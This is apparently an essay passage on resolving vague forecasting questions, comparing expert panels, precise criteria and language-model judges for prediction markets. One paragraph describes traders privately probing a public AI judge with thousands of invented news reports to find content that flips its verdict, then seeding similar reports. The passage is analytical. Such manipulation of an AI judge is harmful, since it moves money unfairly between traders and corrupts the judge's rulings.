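Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reused the three scenarios and asked for the probability that each would be an expert panel's most common choice, telling respondents to allow for disagreement among the experts. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average. This is a real probability, but it is still the probability of a panel's verdict, even though the paper's introduction describes the answers as probabilities that the world will end up in each scenario.

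LEAP's later wording was also better. In spring 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Those who were asked when this would happen, if it did, gave a median year of 2050. The heading above these results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions AGI by 2050 but omits the panel and the condition. An expert who held both median views would see only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance that most panelists will agree by 2050 that AGI exists.

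In both cases the question was sound and the meaning drifted in the reporting.

If the editor uses a panel, she should ask for the probability that most members will say yes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she will say yes, and four fifths of the panel would agree with her however events turn out. The majority would then always match her answer, so the right forecast would be 40%, but the expected share of yes votes would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%.

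### Language models as judges

A model could replace the arbiter. *When prediction markets fail*, published by a venture capital firm's crypto arm, a16z crypto, proposes choosing a model and its instructions when a contract opens. Both would be recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter, so traders could read the instructions before betting. The model would have no money on the outcome, whereas UMA's voters can hold bets on the contracts they settle. ForkLog's *Expert: AI Can Democratise Prediction Markets* attributes the idea to Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford.

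The proposal in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* uses Venezuela's 2024 presidential election as its main example. People traded more than $6 million in contracts on the election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The example raises the question of whether the contracts should have been settled by official information or by a consensus of credible reporting.

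Using a model judge would still require a choice about which source to prefer. If the judge's instructions specify the source, they serve as resolution criteria. Otherwise, the answer depends on the model's biases, which traders would have to discover by testing it.

A model judge's best feature is that it is easy to test. It could rule on 200 imaginary years in country A within minutes, a task no human arbiter would want. The editor could compare a sample of its verdicts with her own, and forecasters could learn how it treats newspaper sales before they commit to a probability.

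She should run each scenario several times, because a model can give different answers to the same text. If it answers yes in 70% of runs, two runs will disagree 42% of the time. According to Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, AI judges are useful only if their decisions are reproducible. Taking the majority answer from many runs would help with random variation, but not with a consistent misreading.

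As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of how accurately or consistently model judges settle vague questions in prediction markets, or how easily traders can manipulate those judges. The accuracy of Bosse and colleagues' automated resolver is weak evidence of how well a judge would handle vague questions, because the resolver applied precise criteria literally. Kaliutau's model judges are closer to the editor's case. Their verdicts depended heavily on their instructions, so a judge's instructions probably need to be written as carefully as resolution criteria.

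Manipulation is a particular worry when the instructions are public. A trader could privately test thousands of invented news reports to find the kind that changes the verdict, then try to get something similar published. Locking in the model in advance prevents tampering, but it also means nobody can repair a weakness that traders have found.

### When to convert and when to appoint a judge

Leaving the question vague removes some errors and creates others, which often fall on different people.

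| Problem | Jail count | Human or model judge | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forced newspaper sale doesn't count | Always | Only if the judge excludes sales | The editor |
| Arrests over a betting ring count as a crackdown | Possible | Unlikely | The editor |
| Nobody can predict the answer in a borderline year | Rare | Common | Forecasters |
| The standard shifts before the verdict | Only if the source changes its methods | Likely with people over long periods | Both |
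| Someone pressures or tricks the judge | Only through the source | Possible | Both |

A judge is better when there is one asker, the deadline is near and little money is involved. The editor could ask three colleagues for probabilities and settle the question herself in December. The colleagues would lose a few points at worst, and she would get a forecast of what she wanted to know.

Precise criteria are the better choice when traders have money at stake, because a discretionary ruling moves money from one group of traders to another. Traders who don't know the arbiter need written rules they can rely on, and a large market gives people a reason to influence whoever decides. The disputes over Maduro and Khamenei show that precise criteria still don't prevent every disagreement.

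Converting a vague question into precise ones is also more attractive when several people are asking it. If the newspapers change hands, a single verdict can't serve both the editor and the lawyer, but two precise questions could give each of them a useful answer. A panel could serve both only if they agreed beforehand to accept its idea of a crackdown.

A long horizon makes both methods harder. Over ten years, a press-freedom organization might close and a government might find methods that no question writer had listed. A judge could adapt to this, but might retire first. Karger and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year survey, so someone will have to reconvene its members in 2030, and few of them will be available in 2099. After ten years of mild repression, a panel might also consider normal what the editor would now call a crackdown. She could guard against this by recording her verdicts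 on forty scenarios today and giving them to the future panel as precedents.

She can also combine the two methods. She is already sure that jailing twenty more journalists for their work would be a crackdown, so the question could resolve yes if that happens and go to an arbiter if it doesn't. Forecasters would know how the most extreme cases resolve, and the arbiter could still count a forced sale of the newspapers as a crackdown.
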